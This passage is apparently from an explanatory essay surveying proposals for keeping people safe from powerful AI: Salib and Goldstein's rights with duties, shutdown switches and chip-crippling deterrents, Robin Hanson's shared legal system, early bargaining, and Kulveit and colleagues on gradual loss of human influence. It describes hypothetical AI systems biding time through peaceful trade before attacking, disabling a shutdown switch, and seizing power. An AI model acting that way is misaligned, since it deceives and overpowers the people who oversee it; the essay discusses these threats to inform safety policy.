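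Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights they want AI systems to have. An AI could lose money or the right to trade if it improved its own abilities without human oversight, bought weapons or invested in political influence. It might also have to report how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, and could apply before anyone was harmed. Enforcing these duties would require regulators who can detect violations and courts that can still seize an AI's assets.

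The duties matter because the rights could backfire. An AI that would lose a fight today might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to become much stronger, and then attack when people had no chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger but think rights would reduce the overall risk. In their model, conflict is almost certain without rights.

Another suggestion is to make AI systems lose more if they attack. An emergency switch to shut them down could deter an attack even if it worked only some of the time. So could a system that crippled the production of advanced chips if an AI seized power, since this would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. Both depend on the AI being unable to disable the system first or replace what it destroyed, and on people not setting it off by accident.

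The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2009 that people could be safe if they shared a legal system with AI. AI systems that trade with one another would need contracts and property too, and robbing people might make every other owner feel less secure. This protection works only if the AI systems can't agree on an exception for humans. The United States made such an exception for the Cherokee, taking their land while settlers' property stayed secure.

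People could also bargain early, while AI systems still depend on them for chips, electricity and permission. In return, people could demand a share of whatever the systems later produce. But an AI that no longer needed people would have little reason to keep its promise. People would need a way to tell in advance whether it would keep it, or a way to punish it if it didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues propose countering the slower loss of influence by measuring how much say people still have in the economy, culture and government, and strengthening it where it is weakening. Governments could reserve certain decisions for people, limit how much power AI systems acquire, and give citizens AI advisers of their own. A country that did this alone might fall behind its rivals, so it would probably need agreements with other countries. It would also have to act while its voters could still influence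 the government.
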